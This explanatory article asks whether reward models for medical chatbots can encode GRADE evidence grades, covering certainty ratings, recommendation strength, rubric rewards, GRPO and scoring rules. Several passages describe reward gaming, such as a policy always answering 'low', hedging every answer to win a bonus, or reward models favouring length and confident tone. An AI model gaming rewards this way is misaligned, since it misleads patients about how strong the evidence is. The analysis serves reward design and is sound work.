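# Can reward models for medical advice encode formal evidence-grading standards?

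## How guideline bodies grade evidence and how a reward trains a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer health questions for patients and clinicians. Developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust its behaviour using a reward, a numerical score used as a proxy for the quality of an answer. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model therefore learns to give answers that score well, which may differ from the answers its designers wanted.

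Guideline bodies, the expert panels that advise clinicians on treatment, grade the evidence behind their advice so that readers can tell a well-tested treatment from a merely plausible one. The most widely used system is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). An informal group of methodologists began work on it in 2000, and according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use it.

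A chatbot can describe a treatment with the same confidence whether forty good trials support it or one poor trial does. Could developers build a reward that favours answers conveying this difference as a guideline panel would grade it? That depends on what a grade is and how a reward changes a model.

### Rating the certainty of evidence

A GRADE assessment starts from a question that specifies a population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025), the first article in a seven-part series in the medical journal *BMJ* restating the essentials of GRADE, gives detailed guidance on framing such questions. "Do steroids help in pneumonia?" is too vague to grade, but reviewers can grade a more specific version: "In adults in hospital with community-acquired pneumonia (pneumonia caught outside hospital), do corticosteroids reduce deaths compared with no corticosteroids?"

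Reviewers then collect all the relevant studies, usually pool their results in a meta-analysis, and rate the certainty of evidence separately for each outcome. A single paper gets its own GRADE rating only if it is the only relevant study. The ratings are high, moderate, low and very low. They express how certain one can be that the true effect, in the Working Group's words, "lies on one side of a particular threshold, or in a particular range".

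A rating needs a threshold, and *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two. One is the null, meaning no effect. The other is the minimal important difference, the smallest change in an outcome that patients perceive as important. To use the second, reviewers have to work with absolute effects, because halving a risk can mean going from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%, and the difference matters to patients. The pooled estimate then determines which claim reviewers rate. If it lies beyond the minimal important difference, they rate their certainty that the effect is important. If it falls short, they rate their certainty that there is little or no effect, and that certainty can be high.

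Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high certainty. Observational studies start at low certainty because patients who received a treatment may differ from those who did not in ways that statistical adjustment misses. However, *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), starts both kinds of study at high and accounts for confounding in later steps.

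Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the starting rating. Each can lower it by one or two levels, as BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains.

Risk of bias covers flaws in how investigators ran the studies, such as staff who could foresee which patient would get the drug, assessors who knew who had received it, and participants who dropped out. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) have reviewers sort the studies into low and high risk and check each group's weight in the pooled estimate. If high-risk studies dominate (they suggest cut-offs of more than 65%, or at least 55%, of the weight), reviewers usually rate down the evidence. If low-risk studies carry an appreciable share of the weight, reviewers leave the rating unchanged. They drop the high-risk studies if the low-risk ones show a substantially different effect, and keep all the studies if the two groups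 agree, because a study at high risk of bias may not have produced a biased result.

*Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence* describes inconsistency as unexplained variation in results between studies, which shows up as statistical heterogeneity. Indirectness, covered in *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025), is a mismatch between the question reviewers want to answer and the one the studies addressed. For instance, trials in healthy 50-year-olds are indirect evidence about frail 85-year-olds.

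Reviewers judge imprecision by whether the 95% confidence interval, the range within which the true effect plausibly lies, crosses the chosen threshold. If it does, they rate down, usually twice if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. *Core GRADE 2* gives the example of a review of reduced-dose steroids for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, which estimated 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 60 fewer to 36 more. To guard against small trials with very large effects, reviewers also check sample size when the interval stays clear of the threshold but the relative risk reduction exceeds roughly 30% to 40%. They compare the total number of patients with the number that a single properly planned trial would need, and rate down if the total is smaller.

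Publication bias is the hardest of the five to judge because reviewers are guessing at studies they cannot see. Guyatt and colleagues cite a set of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published as positive. The usual warning sign is a body of small, industry-funded trials.

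Reviewers can also rate up the certainty of evidence. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, reserves this for observational studies and, rarely, randomised ones. One reason is a large effect. A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 can raise the rating one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 can raise it two. Babies who slept on their fronts had 4.46 times the odds of sudden infant death of those who slept on their backs, and *Core GRADE 4* rates this evidence up one level. Another reason is a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment brings more of the effect. Such a gradient can be misleading. Several studies found that pancreatic cancer rose with coffee consumption, but smoking explained the link, because people who smoked more also drank more coffee. *Guidance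 to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists a third reason, which applies when any remaining confounding would have made the effect look smaller than it is. This could happen if doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients and those patients still did better. The *BMJ* series uses only the first two reasons.

All this looks like arithmetic: start at four, subtract, perhaps add. The people who designed it do not treat it that way. On Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page, where the team behind the series answers readers' questions, one reader describes two good trials with 2,950 patients in all and a relative risk of death of 0.88, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.13. How many levels should come off for imprecision? The reply leans towards two if nothing else is wrong with the evidence, because a 13% rise in deaths is a substantial possibility of harm. But if another domain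 has already cost a level, and "low" seems a fairer overall verdict than "very low", the reply recommends taking off only one. The same interval can therefore cost a different number of levels depending on what else reviewers have found. (How often two careful teams arrive at the same grade is an empirical matter.)

### From certainty to a recommendation

GRADE separates rating the certainty of evidence from making a recommendation. A guideline panel recommends for or against an intervention and grades the recommendation as strong or conditional (some bodies write "weak"). Under *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), a recommendation is strong when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones and conditional when the balance is less clear. The panel considers the certainty of evidence, the size of benefits, harms and burdens, and what patients value. It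 also considers cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity, mostly when it takes the view of a whole population.

Low certainty leads to a conditional recommendation except in special circumstances. A conditional recommendation is a less reliable sign of low certainty, because a panel can be convinced that a drug works and still have other reasons not to recommend it strongly. The World Health Organization's recommendation on GLP-1 drugs for obesity is an example. *WHO issues global guideline on the use of GLP-1 medicines*, an announcement from the Pan American Health Organization, describes the drugs' efficacy as evident but the recommendation as conditional because of limited long-term data, current prices, unprepared health systems and possible effects on equity. A chatbot that interpreted "conditional" as "we don't know whether it works" would misreport that guideline.

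### A worked case: steroids for pneumonia

The pneumonia question shows how much of a grade depends on choices that the final label doesn't show. *Core GRADE 2* takes its numbers from a 2017 Cochrane review of randomised trials, which found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients given corticosteroids, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. Because the evidence comes from randomised trials, its grade starts at high.

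If the reviewers choose the null as their threshold, the whole interval lies on the side of benefit, so they don't rate down for imprecision. Their certainty that steroids prevent some deaths stays high, provided no other domain lowers it. If they instead want to know whether the benefit is important, they might set the minimal important difference at 10 deaths per 1,000. The estimate of 29 is well above that threshold, but the interval extends down to 6, so the rating falls to moderate. If they set the threshold at 5 deaths per 1,000, the whole interval lies above it, and the same trial evidence is rated high again.

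Reviewers assess other outcomes separately. For length of hospital stay, Guyatt and colleagues describe a review with three trials at low risk of bias (1,288 patients) and six at high risk (359 patients). Steroids shortened the stay by one day in the low-risk trials and by 4.41 days in the high-risk trials. The reviewers relied only on the low-risk trials and did not rate down the evidence for risk of bias.

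A panel then has to decide what doctors should do. In 2025 the American Thoracic Society updated its pneumonia guideline. ContagionLive's *2025 American Thoracic Society clinical practice guideline updates* reports that it conditionally recommends steroids for adults in hospital with severe pneumonia, based on low-quality evidence ("quality" is an older word for certainty). A letter to the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*, *Corticosteroids in severe community-acquired pneumonia*, traces that recommendation to a meta-analysis of 13 randomised trials that showed an overall reduction in mortality. The evidence was still rated low, two levels below where randomised trials start.

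The same panel advised against steroids for non-severe pneumonia. The American Thoracic Society's *Treatment with antibiotics and steroids in adults with pneumonia* lists this as a strong recommendation, again based on low-quality evidence, a combination that *Core GRADE 7* limits to special circumstances.

Another panel's guideline, as summarized by the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), instead gives a strong recommendation with moderate certainty for steroids in severe bacterial pneumonia, mainly because hospital deaths fell (relative risk 0.62, interval 0.45 to 0.85). The two populations differ slightly, and the panels may have used different trials and thresholds. Still, anyone choosing a reference grade, which serves as the correct answer when the reward is computed, has to pick between "low, conditional" and "moderate, strong" for what most patients would consider one question.

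### Other schemes, and why a ladder is something else

GRADE is one of several grading systems. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology give each recommendation a class and a level of evidence. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and prevention, gives each recommendation a single letter grade. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine publishes a table of levels meant as a quick guide to finding the likely best evidence.

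| Scheme | Scale for the evidence | Scale for the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE | High, moderate, low or very low, for each outcome | Strong or conditional, for or against |
| American Heart Association | A; B-R (randomised); B-NR (non-randomised); C-LD (limited data); C-EO (expert opinion) | Class 1, 2a, 2b, 3 (no benefit) or 3 (harm) |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | High, moderate or low certainty about net benefit | A, B, C, D, or I for insufficient evidence |
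| Oxford (2011) | Levels 1 to 5, mainly by type of study | None |

The same letter means different things in different grading schemes. An "A" from the heart association describes the evidence, while an "A" from the task force is a recommendation that combines high certainty with a substantial net benefit. The task force's "B" can mean high certainty of a moderate benefit or moderate certainty of a moderate to substantial one, so readers can't tell the certainty from the letter alone. The heart association's panels set class and level independently, so a strong Class 1 recommendation can rest on expert opinion. A reward that checked answers for "grade A" without specifying the scheme would not distinguish a rating of the evidence from a recommendation.

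The Oxford table is closest to what many people picture as "levels of evidence". It ranks systematic reviews of randomised trials at the top, followed by single trials, observational studies, and finally reasoning from biological mechanism. Users can move a study up or down for quality, but its type sets the starting level. Software builders like this kind of ranking because a program can identify the study type from a document. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-R²*, built a system that fetches medical documents for a language model and assigns each one an evidence level from 1 (most credible) to 9. The document's score on this criterion is 9 − (level − 1), so level 1 earns 9 and level 9 earns 1. When documents contradict each other, the system discards those at less credible levels.

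An evidence ladder is a sensible way to choose what to read, but a poor substitute for GRADE. In the pneumonia guideline, the evidence sat on a ladder's top rung and the panel still rated it low. A ladder can also rank evidence too low. *Core GRADE 4* describes a database study of more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy, with no comparison group. Most ladders would put such a study near the bottom. But bleeding and perforation of the bowel hardly ever happen spontaneously in any given 30 days, so the study gives high-certainty estimates of those harms (1.64 and 0.85 per 1,000). A ladder also scores a document, whereas GRADE rates a claim about one outcome relative to one threshold, so a program can't determine whether the rating should be high or moderate by looking at each steroid trial on its own.

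### How a reward changes a model

Engineers call the model being trained the policy. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and therefore to every possible answer. Training shifts those probabilities toward answers that earn higher rewards, so engineers must decide where the reward comes from.

The classic source is human choice. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many thousands of such pairs, engineers train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score r. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

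P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split among raters. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% will choose the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Engineers fit the reward model by adjusting it so that its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the pairs.

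Only differences between scores count, so a score of 1.3 on its own has no meaning. Medical evidence does not appear in the formula and can affect the score only through the raters' choices. Suppose two answers differ only in how confident they sound. If 73% of raters choose the more confident one, its fitted score will be about 1 point higher, whether the evidence behind the answer is graded high or very low. If raters reliably favoured the answer with the correct grade, the reward model could learn that preference instead, but the raters would first have to know the grade. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Rubrics as Rewards* that preference-trained reward models also tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting.

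Their alternative is a rubric, a list of written criteria for one particular question, each with a weight. A judge, which is another language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Write c = 1 if it does and c = 0 if it does not, and w for the weight. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

In their medical experiments, the language model GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 questions, guided by reference answers. Each rubric had 7 to 20 criteria in four categories, and the researchers gave each category a fixed weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. They phrased pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so an answer earned the points by avoiding the pitfall. In a second variant, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10, which the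 researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1.

An invented rubric for the steroid question shows how an evidence grade could enter the reward. The essential criterion is that the answer reports fewer deaths with steroids in severe pneumonia. The important criterion is that it calls this evidence low certainty, the optional one is that it mentions raised blood sugar as a side effect, and the pitfall criterion is that it avoids advising steroids for non-severe cases. The weights add up to 2.9. An answer that omits only the certainty scores 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76, and one that omits only the blood sugar scores 0.90. The rubric gives the evidence grade an explicit weight, which a reward model trained on preferences does not.

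A rubric criterion about certainty has to contain the grade itself, so someone has to supply that grade. Gunjal and colleagues want every criterion to be checkable without outside expertise. "States that the certainty is low" meets this requirement, but "states the certainty correctly" does not, because the judge would have to carry out the GRADE assessment on its own.

Once answers have scores, an algorithm has to turn the scores into changes in the policy. Gunjal and colleagues used group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, 16 in this case, and the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group. The advantage of answer i is

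Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes an answer more probable if it scores above the group average, which gives it a positive advantage, and less probable if it scores below. The standard form of the algorithm also limits how far a single update can move the policy and penalises moving too far from the starting model.

For example, three of four answers to the steroid question might leave out the certainty of the evidence and score 0.76 each, while the fourth includes it and scores 1.00. The mean is 0.82 and the standard deviation 0.10, so the advantages are −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the fourth. A smaller weight on this criterion would narrow the gap in scores but leave the advantages unchanged, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Weights affect the advantages only when answers differ in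 several ways, as they nearly always do.

If none of the answers in a group states the certainty of the evidence, all of them fail that criterion equally, and the policy learns nothing about it from the comparison. GRPO can therefore strengthen a habit only if the policy already shows it at least occasionally. When the reward covers the answer as a whole, every word receives the same advantage, so a correct statement of certainty is reinforced or discouraged along with a wrong dose in the next sentence.

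### Three things that "encoding a standard" could mean

The simplest reward gives points for stating the correct grade. If the reference grade is low, an answer that says "low certainty" earns the points. Developers use similar rewards for mathematics and programming, where a program compares the final answer with a known solution. Gunjal and colleagues show that such a reward is a rubric with one criterion. It is easy to compute and leaves little room for dispute once the reference grade is fixed. But there are only four grades, and a policy that always answered "low" would earn the points on every question whose reference grade is low without appraising any evidence.

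A second version would be a process reward, which scores the individual steps of the appraisal rather than the model's final answer. For the steroid question, it could give credit for recognising that the evidence comes from randomised trials and therefore starts at high, for noticing that an interval of 52 to 6 fewer deaths crosses a threshold of 10, and for taking off a level because of this. These steps can be checked. However, the designers insist on an overall judgement, so a reviewer may take off one level or two for the same interval, depending on the rest of the appraisal. The reward will penalise sound reasoning if it accepts only one sequence of steps as correct.

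The third version rewards wording that fits the grade, instead of labels or steps. GRADE's standard phrasing uses "likely" for moderate certainty and "may" for low. Most patients will never look for a certainty label, so they depend on the wording to tell how certain the evidence is. Wording is also the easiest part to imitate, since a policy can learn to use hedges such as "may" whether the evidence is strong or weak.

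An answer can satisfy one version and fail another. Suppose a panel has rated the evidence on steroids as low certainty. "The evidence is of low certainty. Steroids will cut your risk of dying" has the correct label but then states the effect too confidently. "Steroids may reduce the risk of dying" follows GRADE's wording for low-certainty evidence but includes no label or visible reasoning.

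## What a reward would have to score to follow an evidence grade

A reward that scores an answer's wording needs a list of which phrases fit which grade. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, set out standard phrases for each level of certainty. Except at very low certainty, each sentence on their list combines the certainty of the evidence with the size of the effect. For a moderate reduction in deaths from steroids, the options are:

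| Certainty | Standard wording |
|---|---|
| High | Steroids reduce deaths |
| Moderate | Steroids probably (or likely) reduce deaths |
| Low | Steroids may reduce deaths, or: the evidence suggests steroids reduce deaths |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of steroids on deaths, or: steroids may reduce deaths but the evidence is very uncertain |

Cochrane has adopted this approach for its reviews, according to *There is life beyond the statistical significance*, an article from 2021.

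### Turning the wording into a criterion

A judge needs no medical knowledge to check an answer against this list. If the reference grade is low, the criterion could read: "Says that steroids may reduce deaths, or that the evidence suggests they do, without adding that the evidence is very uncertain." The last clause is needed because "may" is used for both low and very low certainty, so a program that only searched for the word would score them the same. It would also give credit for "you may feel sick", which isn't about deaths. So the criterion has to name the outcome, and the judge has to read the sentence about that outcome.

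The criterion also needs the size of the effect. Santesso and colleagues base the size on the best estimate and account for the width of the confidence interval in the grade. In one of their examples, a treatment raises quality of life by 1.5 points on a scale of 1 to 10, with an interval from 1.2 points worse to 4.2 better. An increase of 1 point is important and the evidence is of low certainty, so the correct sentence is that the treatment "may increase quality of life". Writers can easily mistake an interval that includes zero for "no effect", and a judge model could make the same mistake unless the criterion contains the correct sentence.

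The size of the benefit also depends on the patient, since the same relative risk reduction gives a larger absolute benefit to someone at higher risk. "Slightly" can therefore be the right word for a drug's benefit in one answer but not in another.

It is less clear how well the phrases communicate a grade to patients. Santesso and colleagues developed them through workshops with 80 people and a survey of 110, of whom 72% were methodologists and 13% readers of reviews. Some respondents complained that "may" could mean "may or may not". For low-certainty evidence, 57% found "suggests" unacceptable, though it stayed on the list. The survey measured whether respondents, mostly specialists, accept the phrases, and a patient who has never seen the list cannot know that "may" stands for a formal grade. The guidance also lets authors report the estimate and state the grade explicitly ("moderate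 certainty"). A reward could accept either form or require both.

Santesso and colleagues warn against applying the list automatically because this can produce a series of monotonous statements. A policy trained hard on such a criterion might well produce them. The criterion could allow equivalent phrases, but someone would have to choose them carefully, since loose ones such as "limited evidence" and "insufficient evidence" can confuse readers. The guidance also treats certainty as a continuum and lets authors who are torn between two levels use the wording of either, so a reward that accepted only one would penalise answers that follow the guidance.

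### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the evidence

In 2010, GRADE's wording for very low certainty was "we are uncertain". Survey respondents thought readers could misinterpret this and suggested saying that the evidence is uncertain. The change matters more for a chatbot than for a review, whose authors have spent months reading the studies, because a chatbot's uncertainty may reflect gaps in its own knowledge rather than weak evidence.

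A chatbot that writes "I'm not certain that coenzyme Q10 lowers blood pressure" may lack reliable information about what the trials found, or it may have that information and the trials leave the question open. If the model lacks information, the reader should look up a good review. If the evidence itself is weak, a review won't settle the question, and the decision depends more on what the patient values.

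Let q be the probabilities that the policy assigns to the four possible reference grades. The grade describes the evidence, and the spread of q measures the policy's uncertainty about the grade. A policy that puts 95% on "very low" has little uncertainty about the grade, even though that grade means the evidence is weak. A policy split evenly between "moderate" and "high" has considerable uncertainty about the grade, though both grades describe fairly good evidence.

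A reward can confuse uncertainty in the evidence with the model's own lack of confidence. If it treats every expression of uncertainty as a lack of confidence, it will penalise "the evidence is very uncertain" even when that is the correct grade and should be stated firmly. If it gives credit for any expression of uncertainty, it will accept "I'm not sure, please ask your doctor" as a report on the evidence. A reward for well-calibrated confidence, which compares the model's stated confidence with how often it is right, needs a claim that someone can check. When the trials can't settle whether coenzyme Q10 lowers blood pressure, a better claim to score is "reviewers rate this evidence very low", because a published grade can confirm or refute it.

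### Three rules for scoring a stated grade

In this example with invented numbers, 15% of graders rate the evidence on a question very low, 30% low, 45% moderate and 10% high. The reward uses the grade from one of these graders, chosen at random, as its reference, and the policy has learned the percentages. What should the policy report to maximize its average reward?

The simplest rule pays a fixed bonus whenever the answer contains a hedge. GRADE's wording includes a hedge at every level except high, so "very low", "low" and "moderate" all earn the same bonus. The split among graders doesn't affect the bonus, and unanimity wouldn't either. For example, *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) cites many high-quality randomised trials showing the benefit of inhaled steroids in asthma, but an answer saying that they "may help" would still earn the bonus, so the best policy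 under this rule is to hedge every answer.

**Distance from the reference grade.** A better rule subtracts a third of a point from 1 for each level between the policy's grade and the reference, so a correct grade earns 1 and a grade at the opposite end of the scale from the reference earns 0. In the illustration, "moderate" is one level off for the 30% who chose low and the 10% who chose high, and two levels off for the 15% who chose very low. The average distance is 0.30 + 0.10 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.70 levels, and the average reward is 1 − 0.70/3 = 0.767. "Low" earns 0.733, and "high" and "very low" earn 0.5 each, so the policy should say "moderate".

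This holds generally for the median grade, which is the grade at which the share of graders, added up from the lowest level, passes one half. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) explains that scoring by absolute error makes the median the best report, while squared error makes it the mean. If the levels are numbered from 1 to 4, the mean grade here is 2.5, so a rule based on squared distance would leave "low" and "moderate" exactly tied.

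The distance rule also hides disagreement among graders, because the policy outputs "moderate" whether 45% of them chose that grade or all of them did. Group-relative training (GRPO), which compares each answer with others to the same question, makes this worse. Suppose the reward is averaged over graders, and half the answers in a group give "moderate" and half give "low". When the graders are split, the rewards differ by only 0.033, but dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. Unanimous graders would produce the same advantages, so training pushes towards "moderate" just as hard in both cases.

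Developers seldom train on one criterion alone, and another part of the reward, such as a preference-trained reward model, might favour answers that sound certain. In the illustration, "moderate" scores 0.267 higher than "high". If only "high" earns a bonus for sounding certain, and that bonus is larger than 0.267, "high" scores best even though 90% of graders chose something lower. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which links scores to raters' choices, a gap of 0.267 means that about 57% of raters prefer the more confident answer. A modest preference for confidence would therefore be enough to overturn the grade if a designer added the preference score to the grade reward at full weight.

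Even when graders agree, the rule gives only limited protection against a bonus for answering "high". If every grader chose moderate, "high" would still earn 0.667, and a bonus above 0.333 would make it the best answer. The protection is stronger when the evidence is weak, because the bonus would have to exceed 0.667 if every grader chose low.

**A ranked probability score.** Under this rule the policy gives a probability for each of the four levels instead of picking one. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) traces the score to Epstein, who developed it in 1969 for forecasts of ordered categories such as bands of temperature. With four grades, the formula in *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026), a paper on forecasting esports matches, becomes

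RPS = [(P₁ − E₁)² + (P₂ − E₂)² + (P₃ − E₃)²] / 3

P₁ is the probability that the grade is very low, P₂ that it is low or worse, and P₃ that it is moderate or worse. Each E is 1 if the reference grade falls in the corresponding range and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast has an RPS of 0, so the reward is 1 − RPS.

The score is strictly proper, so a forecaster gets the best expected result only by reporting its actual probabilities. In the illustration, these are 15%, 30%, 45% and 10%, so P₁ = 0.15, P₂ = 0.45 and P₃ = 0.90. The average penalty at each cut-off is P × (1 − P), and the three add up to 0.465. Dividing by 3 gives an average penalty of 0.155, so the average reward is 0.845. A forecast that puts all its probability on one level earns the same reward as it would under the distance rule.

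| Policy's answer | Any-hedge bonus (set at 1) | Distance rule | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Low | 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| Moderate | 1 | 0.767 | 0.767 |
| High | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| The full split (15/30/45/10) | 1 | Does not apply | 0.845 |

The ranked probability score therefore rewards the policy for reporting that graders disagree, but a bonus for certainty can still distort the forecasts. If the total reward also includes 0.1 times the probability placed on "high", the best forecast raises "high" from 10% to 25% and lowers "moderate" from 45% to 30%. Under the distance rule, a bonus of 0.1 for saying "high" changes nothing, because the best answer stays at "moderate" until the bonus passes 0.267 and then jumps to "high". A designer who wants to detect contamination early might prefer forecasts, because they shift gradually and comparing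 them with real grades would reveal the shift.

Strict propriety also guarantees only that a perfect forecast gets the best expected score, and a policy in training makes imperfect forecasts. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019), which argues against the ranked probability score, notes that different proper scores often rank two imperfect forecasts differently. Suppose a question's reference grade is moderate. One forecast puts 50% on moderate and 50% on very low, and another puts 45% on moderate and 55% on low. The Brier score, which adds up squared errors level by level and ignores their order, favours the first forecast. The ranked probability score favours the second because its misplaced probability is only one level from moderate. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) considers this sensitivity to distance essential for ordered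 categories. It suits evidence grades well because calling moderate evidence "very low" misleads a patient more than calling it "low".

The score has two smaller complications. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes the first as a hidden preference for symmetric predictions. If the reference grade is low and two forecasts both give it 60%, the one that puts 20% on each neighbouring grade scores better than the one that puts 40% on moderate. The score also treats the steps between grades as equal, but in practice the step between low and moderate matters most, because Guyatt and colleagues generally reserve strong recommendations for high or moderate certainty. A designer could give that step more weight in the sum, and reporting honest probabilities would still be the best strategy.

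Four percentages would be odd to show a patient. The policy could instead write them in a separate field for the scoring program, but the visible answer might not agree with them, so the wording criterion would still have to apply to the sentence the patient reads.

### Firm advice on weak evidence

So far the reward has scored only what an answer conveys about the evidence. Answers to health questions also tell people what to do, so the reward could include a rule that firm advice requires high certainty. The rule would agree with GRADE in most cases, because a panel that is unsure of a treatment's benefits and harms will rarely be confident that one outweighs the other (*How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, 2023).

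A strong recommendation may still be justified when the evidence is low-quality. Andrews and colleagues give the example of a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, who has a bleed inside the skull. Vitamin K or plasma may limit the bleeding, but only low-quality evidence supports this. A rule that rewards hedged wording whenever the evidence is low-quality would score "treat this immediately" 0 and "you could consider treatment" 1. Training would then make the weaker answer more likely, even though delay could kill the patient.

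Andrews and colleagues describe five "paradigmatic" situations of this kind. In each, the panel would have little regret if later evidence proved the recommendation wrong. Besides the life-threatening emergency, they include cases where low-quality evidence suggests that two treatments work equally well and high-quality evidence shows that one does less harm. A panel may then firmly recommend the less harmful one. Their example is an early stomach lymphoma linked to the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, which can be treated with antibiotics, radiation or removal of the stomach. If the antibiotics fail, the harsher treatments are still available.

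The other situations lead mainly to firm advice against something. Whole-body scans to screen for cancer have uncertain benefits and well-documented harms, including false alarms and invasive follow-up tests. ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drugs, work as well as the alternatives in women planning a pregnancy, but low-quality evidence suggests greater harm. Testosterone has moderate, well-supported benefits for men with a deficiency, but low-quality evidence links it to prostate cancer. A panel therefore strongly recommended against it for men who have that cancer. A reward that required high certainty for every firm statement would discourage these warnings as well.

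Strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence are common. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) examined WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012 and found 456 recommendations with GRADE ratings for both strength and certainty. Of these, 289 were strong, and 160 of the strong ones (about 55%) were based on evidence of low or very low certainty. Researchers call these discordant recommendations.

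Most of the 160 WHO recommendations were not justified exceptions. In 2016, Alexander, Brito and colleagues sorted them by cause in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*. Only 25 fitted one of the five situations. In another 33, the panel had rated the evidence too low, and 29 were good practice statements, which guidelines can give without a formal grade. The remaining 73 should have been conditional.

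Later counts vary widely. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) covered US heart and cancer guidelines, which use their own grading systems. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) covered Irish national guidelines.

| Guidelines | Strong recommendations on low or very low certainty | How many fitted one of the five situations |
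|---|---|---|
| WHO, 2007–2012 | 160 of 289 | 25 of 160 |
| US heart guidelines | 232 of 715 | 26 of 232 |
| US cancer guidelines | 122 of 531 | 40 of 122 |
| Irish national guidelines | 96 of 151, including 18 with no studies | Most of the 78 with studies |

At the far end, *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* classifies 91 of 104 discordant recommendations as appropriate in guidelines that used GRADE, but only 19 of 504 in guidelines on traditional Chinese medicine. Subject matter explains part of the spread, since half the Irish guidelines dealt with emergencies, and the reviewers' judgement probably explains some of the rest. Yao and colleagues' example of an inappropriate recommendation is that doctors should calculate a patient's individual risks before a heart valve procedure. This breaks GRADE's rule because it rests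 on expert opinion, but it's hard to see it as bad advice.

A reward that copies published strength will train the policy to be too firm on recommendations like the WHO's 73. One that instead ties firmness to certainty will penalise firm advice on the other 87, most of which was probably sound. Published strength also reflects considerations other than evidence. Chong and colleagues cite earlier work in which panels worried that readers would ignore conditional recommendations, or had to meet the needs of health ministries.

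The solution is to score certainty and strength separately, each against its own reference. GRADE-based guidelines already use different wording for each. In the *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering* (2025), "clinicians should" marks a strong recommendation and "clinicians can consider" a conditional one. An answer about the warfarin patient could therefore read: "Doctors should give vitamin K or plasma at once, which may limit the bleeding." The recommendation is firm, "may" is GRADE's wording for a low-certainty effect, and a judge can check the two separately. Another criterion could be whether the answer explains why the recommendation is strong despite the low certainty, in this case because the bleed threatens the patient's life. None of the Irish guidelines named the situation that justified their discordant recommendations, so developers would often have to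 supply the reason themselves.

Scoring evidence quality and recommendation strength separately fails when a guideline doesn't separate them. The *International Guideline on the Diagnosis, Treatment, and Monitoring* of long-chain fatty acid oxidation disorders, a group of rare metabolic diseases, uses a modified form of GRADE. Its "weak" label can mean either that the evidence is poor or that good studies show little difference between two options. Developers would have to check the underlying appraisal to find out which, or leave such recommendations out of the training set.

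### Outdated and missing grades

All these rules assume that a correct reference grade exists and that the reward has access to it. Each grade has to specify the outcome, population, comparison and threshold, because evidence on the same treatment can be stronger for one outcome than for another. In life-threatening blastomycosis, a fungal infection that has spread through the body, high-quality evidence shows that the drug amphotericin is more toxic than itraconazole, while low-quality evidence suggests that it saves more lives. An answer that called the evidence on amphotericin low-certainty would be wrong about the side effects. The judge also has to match each claim in the answer to the right reference grade.

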